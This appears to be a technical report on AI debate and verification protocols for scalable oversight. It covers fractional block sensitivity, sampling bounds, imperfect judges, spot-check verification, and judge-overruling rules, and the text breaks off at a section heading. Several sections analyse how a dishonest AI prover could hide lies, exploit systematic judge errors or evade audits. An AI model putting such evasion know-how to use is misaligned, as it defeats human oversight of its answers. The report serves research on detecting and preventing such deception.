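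Software is another candidate. In one of the paper's examples, Alice writes a large change to a program and Bob reviews it. Bob may not be able to find a bug, but he can estimate where bugs are likely and lower his probability that those parts are correct. Alice therefore has to supply enough tests to make the whole change credible, even if no single test does. But if Alice misread the specification, she may write the same misreading into every test.

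Long proofs are the clearest case where the approach fails. Every step has to be right, and five people checking the same step don't provide five independent reasons to believe it, especially if it contains a mistake that people tend to miss. A second proof by a different method would be independent evidence, but a theorem may have only one known proof. The corrected paper suggests that debaters write mathematical subclaims as proofs in Lean, which software can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the fuzzier ones. The paper calls this an optimistic hope, because it assumes that the problems people care about split neatly into these two groups. Someone would also have to judge whether the statement in Lean means the same thing as the original claim.

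Barnes's translation example, which she credits to Christiano, is another hard case. The model's reasons for a particular translation may be spread across patterns in a huge body of text. A person who doesn't know the language can check that the English is fluent, that it suits the context, and that the same word gets the same meaning elsewhere. A wrong translation could pass all three checks simply because Alice designed it to be plausible, so the checks may not be independent evidence.

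Many questions developers want to ask an AI system probably fall between drug trials and translation. Pfau proposes a dataset of textbook questions, which he calls "proof advice" problems, as a stand-in for research advice in general, such as which experiment to run next. A debater who honestly says that the textbook uses a certain theorem might argue that the theorem appears in the previous chapter, that it gives the shortest proof, and that the author uses it often. All three arguments fail if the author wanted the chapter to stand on its own. Irving also wants datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because he thinks the scalable oversight experiments since the original trials have lacked the power to detect the problem.

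## A protocol that rejects arguments too sensitive to small errors

Adding evidence underneath a fragile argument doesn't reliably make it stable, but a protocol can measure how fragile the argument is. Prover-estimator debate doesn't do this. Its stability condition refers to the correct answers to the subclaims, which Bob and the judge may not know, so the only sign of an unstable argument is that Alice earns very little. Li and colleagues designed a protocol in which Alice must answer each subclaim as she introduces it. From her answers and the aggregation rule, Bob can calculate how sensitive her conclusion is to small errors. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation.

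### Fractional block sensitivity

Suppose Alice has answered all *q* subclaims of a claim. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing her answers to exactly those subclaims reverses the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity of her argument is the largest total weight that one can spread over the sensitive blocks without any subclaim carrying more than 1. If *w*<sub>*B*</sub> is the weight on block *B*, the problem is to

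maximise Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, subject to *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>*B*∋*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear. It has a partner, called its dual, which puts a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> on each subclaim instead:

minimise Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, subject to *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>*i*∈*B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*

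Both programs have the same optimal value, and together they describe a game of hide-and-seek: Alice hides her wrong answers in a sensitive block, and a checker looks at one subclaim. If both play optimally, the checker picks each subclaim with probability proportional to *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, Alice picks each block with probability proportional to *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, and the checker finds a wrong answer with probability 1 divided by the fractional block sensitivity.

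The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits it to Tal and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) presents it alongside two whole-number measures, the packing number and the hitting number. The packing number is the largest number of sensitive blocks that can be chosen without overlap. The hitting number is the fewest subclaims that include at least one from every sensitive block. In the earlier majority vote, where 66 of 99 subclaims are true, the packing number is 3 and the hitting number is 50, because a checker must confirm 50 subclaims to be certain. With fractional weights, both numbers become 3.9. A checker who accepts less than certainty can have a good chance of finding an error with much less work.

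To prove what the sensitivity of an argument is, one needs only a set of weights for each program that give the same total. Four cases show how it behaves:

- *All of* n *subclaims must be true, and Alice says they are.* Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and can carry a weight of 1, so the total is *n*. A weight of 1 on every subclaim also solves the dual.
- *A majority must be true, and Alice says two thirds are.* A sensitive block has to reverse at least one sixth of all the answers, taken from the two thirds she calls true. Spreading weight evenly over the smallest such blocks gives (2/3)/(1/6) = 4. For 66 of 99 the exact value is 66/17, which matches the earlier ρ of about 3.9.
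- *A majority must be true, and Alice says 50 of 99 are.* Reversing any one of the 50 reverses the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 50.
- *One particular subclaim decides the conclusion.* Every sensitive block contains that subclaim, which can carry a weight of at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1.

| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that reverse it | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 must be true, and all are | 1 | 99 |
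| A majority must be true, and 50 of 99 are | 1 | 50 |
| A majority must be true, and 66 of 99 are | 17 | 3.9 |
| One particular subclaim decides | 1 | 1 |
| One true subclaim is enough, and all 99 are true | 99 | 1 |

The number of errors needed to reverse a conclusion is a poor guide to its sensitivity. For example, the following two arguments both have a sensitivity of 1. In the first, the conclusion depends on a single subclaim, so one error reverses it, but a checker knows exactly where to look. In the second, any one of 99 true subclaims is enough to establish the conclusion, so reversing it takes errors on all 99, and a checker will find an error in whichever subclaim they examine.

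The measure also differs between the two sides of a question. Alice's argument has a sensitivity of 99 if she says that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of 99 intervals, but a sensitivity of 1 if she says that it has a factor in the seventh interval.

### The rules

The participants agree on an aggregation rule, a depth *d* and a limit ρ on sensitivity. Alice answers the main question, and each round then goes as follows:

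1. Alice breaks the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers all of them. If the aggregation rule doesn't turn these answers into her answer to the claim, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the total weight is more than ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*<sub>*i*</sub>/Σ<sub>*j*</sub>*t*<sub>*j*</sub>. It becomes the next claim, along with the answer Alice has just given.

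After *d* rounds the judge answers the last subclaim, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

Bob's probabilities can be very unequal. Suppose a conclusion requires one key subclaim and a majority of 99 others to be true, and Alice says 66 of the 99 are true. The key subclaim gets a weight of 1 and each of the 66 gets 1/17, so the total is about 4.9. Bob picks the key subclaim about 20% of the time and each of the 66 about 1.2% of the time. If he picked evenly from all 100 subclaims, he would catch a lie about the key one only 1% of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* relies on a robustness condition that, as Li and colleagues point out, corresponds to the special case of equal weights.

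The dual program has one constraint for each sensitive block, so *q* subclaims can produce up to 2<sup>*q*</sup> constraints. With 99 subclaims, Bob couldn't list them all for an arbitrary rule, but for a simple vote he can write down the solution directly.

An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate if the judge makes no mistakes. Her answers are correct and therefore consistent, her argument passes the sensitivity check, and the judge confirms whichever leaf Bob reaches. She has to answer every subclaim she introduces, but she introduces subclaims only along the path Bob chooses. With 99 subclaims per round and three rounds, she gives 297 answers per debate.

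### How often Bob catches a wrong answer

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's answer to the main question is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>, whatever strategy she uses.

In a round where her answer to the current claim is wrong and she passes both checks, let *B* be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. *B* can't be empty, because the aggregation rule never turns correct answers into a wrong conclusion. *B* is a sensitive block, because reversing her answers in it makes all her subclaim answers correct, which changes the conclusion from wrong to correct.

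The dual program gives every sensitive block a total weight of at least 1, and the check in step 2 ensures that all the weights together add up to at most ρ. The chance that Bob picks a wrongly answered subclaim is therefore

P[*i* ∈ *B*] = Σ<sub>*i*∈*B*</sub>*t*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub>*t*<sub>*j*</sub> ≥ 1/ρ

If he does, Alice begins the next round with another wrong answer, and the same argument applies. The bound holds after any sequence of earlier moves, so she can't improve her chances by adapting to Bob's picks. After *d* rounds, the debate has reached a wrongly answered leaf with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>, and the judge rules against her at any such leaf. If she fails a check along the way, she loses sooner.

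With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer in each debate. Running 191 debates gives him at least a 95% chance of catching it at least once, because (63/64)<sup>191</sup> is just under 0.05. The judge answers at most 191 questions, whereas the full tree, with 99 subclaims per claim, has 970,299 leaves. If Alice's argument instead required all 99 subclaims to be true at every level, the same method would need about 2.9 million debates, and checking the whole tree would take less work.

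The saving grows with the size of the tree. With ρ = 4 and *q* = 99, ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is roughly the number of leaves raised to the power 0.3. A tree with ten levels has about 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> leaves, and Bob needs about 3 million debates. This is still a lot for one question, and allowing arguments that are more sensitive to errors requires even more.

An argument can also pass because it is small. If Alice splits a claim into only four subclaims, all of which must be true, the sensitivity is 4. With three levels, she can therefore defend a proof of 64 steps in which every step matters. Bob's chance of catching a lie is 1 in 64 both in this small, fragile proof and in a tree of 970,299 leaves with comfortable majorities. Barnes had said that stability and compactness could substitute for each other, and ρ<sup>*d*</sup> quantifies this trade-off.

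### What changes from prover-estimator debate

Both protocols accept the same kinds of argument. In prover-estimator debate, a dishonest Bob can doubt each subclaim with probability at most ε, and ρ-stability requires that these doubts give the wrong conclusion a probability of at most ρε. Dividing the probability he puts on each set of wrong answers by ε gives weights on blocks, and the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The most doubt he can cast on the conclusion is therefore ε times the fractional block sensitivity, and he can reach this maximum when ε is small. The 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* contains this proof.

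So the same linear program measures how thinly a dishonest Bob can spread his doubts and a dishonest Alice can spread her lies. Stability uses the correct answers, while the new protocol uses the answers Alice states, which are the same if she is honest.

The new protocol's guarantees are stronger, though. In prover-estimator debate, Bob succeeds only on average over a distribution of questions, and his strategy has to be built around a particular Alice. In the new protocol, he has at least a ρ<sup>−*d*</sup> chance of success on every question that Alice answers wrongly, and he uses the same method against every Alice. Irving argued, when discussing prover-estimator debate, that any result of this kind requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. The new protocol's proof doesn't need that assumption. Bob never has to decide whether a subclaim is true, and Alice can be arbitrarily capable.

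This rule also handles obfuscated arguments. If Alice hides one flaw among ten subclaims that must all be true, a protocol with ρ = 4 rejects the argument at once, without either debater having to find the flaw. But an honest Alice also loses if the only argument she knows has that structure. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction because they think one should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments at each step and fails if one of them changes.

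They also say that honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does, whereas prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is exactly true for an honest Alice, who always wins, but only approximately true for Bob, and only when the debate is repeated many times. In a single debate, a Bob who knows where Alice has lied does better by going straight to the lie than by sampling, because he wins every time instead of once in 64.

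Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable and tractable, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. A dishonest Alice can still win up to 63 of every 64 debates against a Bob who follows the recipe. Honesty may therefore raise her win rate by as little as 1.6 percentage points, and training might take a long time to pick up such a small difference.

### Why no protocol can do much better

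The resources the protocol needs grow with ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, and Li and colleagues prove that, for a given tree, no other protocol can avoid this. This holds even if the judge and an honest Bob are combined into a single checker who can see the whole tree, talk to Alice as much as they like, and consult the human-judgment oracle *m* times, choosing each question based on the previous answers. The proof assumes that every leaf is a different question and that every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ.

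The theorem says that for any such checker there is a second possible oracle that gives the main question the opposite answer, although the checker's probability of accepting Alice's answer changes by at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. The proof constructs this oracle by finding a set of leaves that matters to the conclusion and that the checker rarely looks at:

1. *One claim.* Suppose the checker looks at one subclaim, chosen with any probabilities. Pick a sensitive block at random in proportion to the weights *w*<sub>*B*</sub>. Each subclaim is in it with probability at most 1/ρ, so on average the checker looks inside the block with probability at most 1/ρ. At least one block must be no worse than this average.
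2. *The whole tree.* Find such a block among the top subclaims, counting how often the checker looks anywhere beneath each one. Do the same beneath each subclaim in that block, and continue down to the leaves. Each level reduces the share of the checker's attention by a factor of ρ, so the final set of leaves gets at most ρ<sup>−*d*</sup> of it. With *m* consultations, the chance of looking at any of these leaves is at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.
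3. *The second oracle.* Reverse the oracle's answers on those leaves and nowhere else. This reverses the answer to the main question. Unless the checker looks at one of these leaves, everything they see is the same as before, so they give the same verdict.

If a checker always accepts correct answers and catches wrong ones 95% of the time, then *m* must be at least 0.95ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4 and three levels (*d* = 3), the minimum is 61 consultations. The protocol uses 191, about three times as many.

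The bound counts Bob's consultations as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate can handle the same tree with one answer from the judge, but the debaters must work through all 970,299 leaves. A protocol can move work from the judge to Bob, but it can't reduce their total below the bound.

Therefore, no weaker condition on the tree would be enough for the same number of consultations. If designers allowed arguments with a sensitivity of 8 at every claim, a tree with three levels could need at least 486 consultations under any rules. Li and colleagues conclude that fractional block sensitivity exactly characterises the problems that debate can solve efficiently by recursive decomposition.

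The bound requires every leaf to be a different question. If all 99 subclaims of a claim ended in the same question, one answer would settle all of them and the bound would fail. More generally, the theorem assumes that the oracle's answer to one question gives no information about its answer to any other.

### Human judgment as a black box

The theory treats human judgment as a black box, so nobody in a debate can inspect how it produces its answers. This limitation strongly affects which protocols work.

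One of the best-known theorems in complexity theory is that a single powerful prover can convince a limited verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof translates the problem into arithmetic. "*x* and *y*" becomes the product *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). With 0 for false and 1 for true, these formulas give the usual logical values, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as *x* = 5. The verifier tests the prover's claims at random numbers, where a false claim is very unlikely to pass.

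People can't take part in such a test. If a computation includes the question "Does this study have a clear flaw?", the verifier may need the answer to a version in which one of the bits that encode the question is 5 instead of 0 or 1, and no such question exists. The theorem isn't true in general for computations that can query a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* gives this as the reason earlier results about single provers don't immediately carry over to AI safety.

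Complexity theorists say that a result *relativises* if it remains true when everyone can consult the same black box. The 2018 theorem about debate and PSPACE relativises because its proof has two debaters take turns choosing the values in a formula, which works just as well if evaluating the formula involves asking a person. Competition between the debaters makes up for the verifier not having the arithmetic.

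Li and colleagues therefore see two possible ways past their lower bound. The first is to stop treating human judgment as a black box. They think it implausible that the arithmetic methods could be adapted to do this, since that would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgment, but a milder assumption about how people's answers relate to one another might still help. The second is to make better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which plays no part in the sampling recipe.

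The proof of the lower bound assumes that the checker starts out knowing nothing about which leaves are false, so the bound doesn't cover knowledge Bob had before the debate began. This leaves some reason for hope, because a trained model has already learned a lot about how people answer questions. If one of Alice's 99 papers is a famous fraud, for example, Bob doesn't need to sample to find it. But a protocol that lets Bob use such knowledge against Alice also lets him use it against the judge.

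### When the judge can be wrong

These theorems all assume that the judge answers correctly. The following derivation, which is original to this report, drops that assumption. It keeps the protocol's other rules and at first assumes that trusted software, rather than Bob, draws the subclaims.

The protocol can tolerate accidental errors, which shrink the gap between the loss rates of a dishonest and an honest Alice but don't eliminate it. Suppose the judge gets each question wrong 10% of the time, independently at each reading. An honest Alice then loses 10% of debates. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a dishonest Alice loses at least (1/64)(0.9) + (63/64)(0.1), or 11.25%. In general, with *d* levels and an error rate of *e* below one half, the gap is at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>(1 − 2*e*).

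Telling 10% from 11.25% with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction would take about 6,600 debates, and designers would also have to know the judge's error rate quite precisely. They would need fewer answers if they asked each final question 15 times and took the majority, which is wrong only about once in 30,000 cases. The original 191 debates then need 2,865 answers, and an honest Alice has less than a 1% chance of losing any of the debates.

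Repetition doesn't help if the errors are systematic. Let *a* be the probability that a debate with an honest Alice ends on a leaf the judge gets wrong, and let *b* be the same probability for a dishonest Alice. The honest Alice loses with probability *a*. The dishonest Alice reaches a leaf that she has answered wrongly with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>, but in the worst case all the judge's errors are on those leaves, so she may lose with probability only ρ<sup>−*d*</sup> − *b*. Her losses are certain to be more frequent than the honest Alice's only if

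*a* + *b* < ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>

If *b* reaches ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>, a dishonest Alice might never lose. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the judge's error rate on sampled leaves therefore has to be below 1.6%, or below 0.8% if the rate is the same in both cases.

The tree of majority votes gives an example of such a failure. If Alice's main claim is false, she can say at every level that 66 of the 99 subclaims are true, even though 17 of those 66 are false wherever the claim above them is false. As in the earlier three-level tree, this produces 4,913 false leaves that she calls true. A judge who wrongly accepts exactly those leaves is wrong about 0.5% of all leaves, or 1.7% of the leaves that the software might draw, and never catches her.

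The same threshold applies to an honest argument. The judge's errors can overturn it only if they form a sensitive block at the top, with further blocks beneath it all the way down. A debate ends in such a set of errors with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. So if *a* is smaller than ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>, people who worked through the honest Alice's whole tree would reach the right answer despite their mistakes. Irving had distinguished this question from whether debate finds the answer, which here requires the stricter condition that *a* and *b* together stay below the threshold.

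Designers would also have to allow Alice some losses. If *a* is 0.5%, an honest Alice has about a 62% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. If *b* is also 0.5%, a rule based on the number of losses could separate honest from dishonest answers with about 2,600 debates.

Depth makes the condition harder to meet. With ρ = 4, one level allows a total error rate of 25%, two levels allow 6.3%, and ten levels allow about one in a million. Splitting a claim further should make the judge's questions easier, but an extra level helps only if it reduces the judge's error rate by more than a factor of ρ.

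This calculation does not cover human errors in judging whether a decomposition is valid. The proof requires that a wrong answer to a claim imply a wrong answer to some subclaim, which is true only if the subclaims settle the claim under the aggregation rule. Li and colleagues require people to be able to verify this easily, and they let the rule reject decompositions that are too hard to verify. If people wrongly accept a decomposition at the top of the tree, Alice can defend a false conclusion with subclaims that are all true, and sampling will never find an error.

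The result depends heavily on who chooses the subclaims. With a perfect judge, an honest Alice is safe whatever Bob picks, so the theorem doesn't require a dishonest Bob to follow the recipe. But if the judge is imperfect, he would pick the subclaims the judge gets wrong, like the informed Bob in the 1,000-step argument, and training him to win would reward him for learning which ones those are.

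Having software draw the subclaims removes that opportunity. But software can also check the sensitivity, so Bob has nothing left to do, and the protocol becomes a random audit of a single AI system. An honest Bob who knows where a lie is can no longer point to it, so the chance of finding it in one debate goes back to 1 in 64.

Even then, Alice writes the subclaims, so she can look for a kind of question that the judge reliably gets wrong and use it at each of her 4,913 false leaves. The error rate *b* is therefore the judge's error rate on the questions she chooses, not on typical questions. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats features such as counterarguments and judge training as part of the tree's design, separate from the protocol that selects what to check. One open problem UK AISI lists for prover-estimator debate is how Bob might block questions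 that exploit a systematic human bias. In Li and colleagues' protocol, he can object that an argument is too sensitive, but not that the judge will get a question wrong.

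## Checking a single AI when some judgments are corrupted

Software could take over Bob's job in Li and colleagues' protocol, and *How to Avoid Debate* has no Bob at all. Alice has to prove her answer to a *verifier*, a program with little computing time that can pass a few questions to the judge. The paper avoids debate because developers may not be able to arrange what it requires, which is two AI systems of equal ability, with the right incentives to debate and at least one of them truthful.

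Removing Bob leaves a single prover. According to the paper, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover system of this kind can handle every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on all of the judge's answers, and no answer gives any information about the others, the verifier has to check them all. The paper therefore restricts either the computation or the judge.

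### A record that can absorb changes

The computation is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that send a question to the judge and output the yes-or-no answer. The verifier has a short description of the whole circuit before Alice begins. Running the circuit on an input *x* produces a record *Q* of ℓ questions and the judge's answers.

Let *C*<sup>𝒪</sup>(*x*) be the result when the judge 𝒪 answers, and *C*<sub>*Q*′</sub>(*x*) the result when the circuit reads its answers from some other record *Q*′. The circuit is *ε-robust* if, for every input *x*,

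*C*<sub>*Q*′</sub>(*x*) = *C*<sup>𝒪</sup>(*x*) for every *Q*′ that is ε-close to *Q*

If no question depends on an earlier answer, ε-close means that the two records differ in at most εℓ places.

Because the condition covers every such record, it covers chosen changes as well as random ones. Alice may study all the answers and change the εℓ that matter most, and the result still has to stand. For example, suppose she claims that most of 1,000 answers are "yes" when only 400 are. She has to turn 101 "no" answers into "yes", however cleverly she picks them, so this record meets the condition with ε = 0.1. (The worked examples in this section are original to this report.)

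The condition is harder to meet when later questions depend on earlier answers. After someone changes an answer, the circuit determines which questions now follow, and the judge's real answers to those questions go into the record. Only the deliberate changes count towards the limit. If the first answer decides which of two sets of 999 questions comes next, changing that one answer can replace the entire record, so both sets must lead to the same result.

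The condition must also hold for every input, so a majority vote qualifies only if no input produces a close vote. A designer could avoid this restriction by having Alice prove that at least 601 of her 1,000 answers are "yes". If at most 100 answers in her record are false, at least 501 of the "yes" answers are true, which is still a majority. An honest Alice would fail when the vote is close, but a dishonest one couldn't use a close vote to mislead the verifier. The safety margin is then required of the answers Alice states, as in Li and colleagues' protocol.

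### Forty-four spot checks

With 1,000 answers and ε = 0.1, a record that leads to a false result contains more than 100 false answers. If the verifier picks one entry at random and asks the judge its question, the chance of missing all the false answers is below 90%. With 44 independent picks, that chance is below 0.9<sup>44</sup>, or about 0.97%. For a million answers and the same ε, 44 checks give the same bound.

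A record with only one false answer would pass the 44 checks about 96% of the time. This is harmless because one false answer can't change the result of a computation that tolerates 100.

The condition excludes tasks like the *How to Avoid Debate* version of the legal contract example. If all 1,000 passages must be correct, one false answer can get a bad contract approved, so the verifier has to check nearly every passage. The paper suggests that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but it leaves a formal account to future work.

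Taking a majority vote over five answers per passage doesn't solve the contract's problem. There are then 5,000 answers, and three false ones are enough to approve a bad passage. That is 0.06% of the record, compared with 0.1% with one answer per passage. Voting corrects scattered mistakes, but it makes deliberately chosen ones slightly easier to hide, as it did in prover-estimator debate.

### Fixing the record before the checks

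Random checks work only if Alice can't adjust her record after learning which entries the verifier will look at. The verifier must also know that the record really produces the result she claims. The simplest protocol in the paper achieves both with cryptography:

1. Alice runs the whole circuit and writes down every question and answer.
2. She sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the record, computed with a hash tree. She can later reveal any single entry and show that it matches the fingerprint, but she can't feasibly make two different entries match.
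3. She proves that she knows a record that matches the fingerprint and makes the circuit return "yes". A protocol that Kilian published in 1992 lets her do this without sending the record.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, Alice reveals them, and the judge answers the same questions. Alice fails if any answer differs.

Step 2 does the job that cross-examination did in debate, since it makes Alice commit to everything before anyone chooses where to look.

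With ε = 0.1, step 4 takes 20 checks, which miss a sufficiently corrupted record at most 13.5% of the time. The theorem states a looser limit of 1/2 on the chance that a false claim passes. Seven independent runs bring that limit below 1%.

Honest mistakes are a problem here, even though the circuit can tolerate them. In the theory, Alice can consult the judge at every step, but in practice she would have to predict most of the answers. If 1% of her predictions are wrong, she has about a 36% chance of failing at least one of 44 checks. A more lenient rule would be to check 100 entries and allow up to three mismatches. Alice would then fail about 1.8% of the time if 1% of her answers were wrong, and pass less than 0.8% of the time if more than 10% were false.

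### Proofs and arguments

Complexity theorists call the protocol above an *argument* because its guarantee holds only against a prover with limited computing power, whereas a *proof* holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. With enough computing power, Alice could find two records with the same fingerprint and show the verifier whichever entries suited her. For AI oversight, limiting her computing power seems a mild assumption compared with requiring Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. It means assuming that Alice can't break a well-designed hash function, which is a much more specific feat than being better informed than Bob.

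The paper also constructs more involved proofs for robust circuits. Their main tool is an interactive proof of proximity, which lets a verifier read a few entries of a long record and reject it if it is far from every record that would support the claim. The standard version assumes that the record is fixed in advance and Alice can't alter it, but here Alice supplies the entries after the verifier has asked for them.

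If no question depends on an earlier answer, the AI cannot cheat. It must prove that the questions it reports are the ones the circuit produces, and the judge confirms the answers. The verifier therefore sees entries from the true record. If the claim is false, that record differs in many entries from any record that would support the claim.

If questions depend on earlier answers, the verifier can't easily tell which questions the circuit would have asked, so Alice first sends a checksum for each level of questions. Each checksum is long enough to single out one record among those close to a fixed record for that level. The verifier then goes from the last level to the first, checking that the questions at each level follow from the answers below it.

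The table gives the resources required, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors and the overhead of handling long questions. *n* is the length of the input, *D* is the depth of the circuit, *d* is the number of levels of questions, and a false claim passes a proof with probability at most 2<sup>−σ</sup>.

| Protocol | Questions for the judge | Verifier's computing time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
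| Proof, robust circuit, independent questions | σ/ε | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *D* |
| Proof, robust circuit, dependent questions | σ*d*/ε | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *dD* |
| Argument, robust circuit | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | constant |
| Argument, low-degree judge | 1 | *n* | log *n* |

In all four, the honest Alice's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit. As in doubly-efficient debate, she has to carry out the whole computation.

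The proofs can save the judge time even when they don't save the verifier any. The term εℓ*D* grows with the length of the record, and for a deep circuit it can exceed the work of running the circuit with the answers already known. A designer can reduce it by choosing a smaller ε, since a circuit that tolerates 10% false answers also tolerates 0.01%. With a million answers and a depth of 100, ε = 0.0001 brings both εℓ*D* and 1/ε to 10,000. But the judge then has to answer on the order of 10,000 questions, compared with about ten at ε = 0.1.

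### A judge with algebraic structure

The last protocol in the table assumes that a low-degree polynomial computes the judge's answers, instead of requiring a robust circuit. Its inputs and outputs are elements of a large finite field, a number system in which one can add, multiply and divide. The polynomial gives the judge's answers on inputs that encode real questions, but the verifier may also evaluate it at any other element of the field.

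Alice encodes all her questions in one polynomial, *G*, so that *G*(*i*) is the *i*th question. She encodes the answers in another, *F*, which should satisfy *F*(*z*) = 𝒪(*G*(*z*)) everywhere. She commits to both polynomials and proves that they make the circuit return "yes". She then receives a random point *u* and reveals *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*). The verifier asks the judge a single question, whether 𝒪(*G*(*u*)) equals *F*(*u*).

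One check is enough because two different polynomials of degree at most *k* can agree at no more than *k* points. If Alice falsifies even one answer, *F* differs from the correct polynomial almost everywhere. With a degree of 100 million and a field of 2<sup>128</sup> elements, a check at a random point misses the difference less than once in 10<sup>30</sup> tries. The check therefore catches a single chosen error as easily as a thousand, so the contract with 1,000 passages would no longer be a problem.

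Human judgment almost certainly doesn't have this structure. As in the arithmetic proof about PSPACE, the verifier would need an answer for *G*(*u*), which almost never encodes a real question.

A stored database is a much better fit. Any table of yes-or-no entries extends to a low-degree polynomial, and someone who holds the whole table can calculate the polynomial's value at any point. Developers could apply this to human judgment by collecting people's answers to a fixed list of questions in advance. People would have to answer every question on the list, but developers could reuse the answers for many checks.

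The paper presents the result as a first step towards judges that a simple machine-learning model could learn. But if developers replaced human judges with such a model, the protocol would verify only that Alice's result agrees with the model. She could still exploit any question on which the model and people disagree.

### From a corrupted fraction to block sensitivity

A robust record also has limited fractional block sensitivity. Every set of changes that reverses its result contains more than εℓ answers. Give each of the ℓ answers a weight of 1/(εℓ). Every such set then has a total weight above 1, which is what the dual program requires, and all the weights together add up to

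ℓ × 1/(εℓ) = 1/ε

The sensitivity is therefore at most 1/ε, or 10 when ε is 0.1. Li and colleagues give this derivation in a footnote. Unequal weights can give a lower sensitivity. In the example where 600 of the 1,000 answers are really "no", a false majority requires changing at least 101 of those 600, and the sensitivity is 600/101, or about 5.9.

The converse is false. If one known answer out of 1,000 decides the result, the sensitivity is 1, but changing that answer, which is 0.1% of the record, can reverse the result. Bounded sensitivity is therefore the weaker requirement for a fixed set of answers.

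Li and colleagues nevertheless consider the two frameworks incomparable. Their protocol fixes only the rule for combining answers at each step, and Alice invents the subclaims as the debate proceeds. In the single-prover protocol, the circuit determines in advance how every question arises, but it can combine the answers in any way and doesn't have to be a tree.

In the three-level tree of comfortable majorities, about 0.5% of the leaves have to be false to overturn the result. If Alice wrote out the whole tree, 591 uniform spot checks would therefore have a 95% chance of finding a false leaf. Li and colleagues' protocol reaches the same chance by asking the judge 191 questions, and Alice gives only about 57,000 answers over all the debates.

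### What changes without an opponent

An opponent is most useful when an argument is fragile, because it can point the judge to the one flaw, such as a bad passage in a contract. A verifier checking a single AI has no opponent to do this, so it needs the argument to be robust unless the judge has algebraic structure.

But nobody can steer the verifier toward a corrupted judgment either. If the judge would wrongly reject one of an honest Alice's 1,000 answers, 44 random checks would include that answer about 4% of the time, whereas a dishonest Bob who knew about the error could choose it every time. Random checks don't make the judge's own answers more accurate. As Irving points out, the theory assumes that running the full computation with those answers would be safe.

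Fixing the circuit in advance also limits, but doesn't remove, Alice's ability to choose questions that the judge gets wrong. In the contract example, she wrote the document used as input, so she can phrase a bad clause so that people approve it, and the circuit's questions will then be about that wording.

The larger drawback is that someone has to know how to do the task. The verifier in *How to Avoid Debate* has a description of the computation but lacks the resources to run it. If no person knows how to break a research project into steps, there may be no circuit to give the verifier. The paper leaves that case open, as well as the experimental question of which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for spot checks.

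## Allowing a debater to overrule a fraction of the judge's answers

Spot checks, large samples and limits on sensitivity all test Alice's answers against the judge's, so they can't help when the judge is wrong. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving proposed handling this case by letting Bob overrule the judge on a limited share of questions. Alice wins only if her conclusion still holds after Bob's changes.

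### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

The post models the judge as a function *H* that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. A procedure *M* queries *H*, and *M*(*H*) is the result. *M* is usually the full tree of subclaims, with the judge answering every leaf. Running *M* takes too much work, so debate serves as a shortcut to *M*(*H*).

Theories of debate generally assume that *M*(*H*) is safe. UK AISI considers this a strong assumption, because *M* would have to work around every systematic error in *H* just by asking different questions. Designers are more likely to start with a procedure *N* that would be safe if the judge made no errors, or only random ones, but isn't safe with real people. They then need an assumption about how wrong people are, which they can use either to design a new debate protocol, or to turn *N* into a more robust procedure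 and run an existing protocol on it.

Irving's candidate assumption is that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ:

P<sub>*x*∼μ</sub>[*H* is wrong about *x*] ≤ ε

This limits how many errors there are without saying where they are. If designers know where some errors are, they can deal with those separately, for instance by keeping the questions away from the judge. Since averaging removes random noise, the examples below count the judge as wrong about a question when people's usual answer to it is wrong. (The numbers in these examples are illustrative and don't come from the post.)

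### The overruling rule

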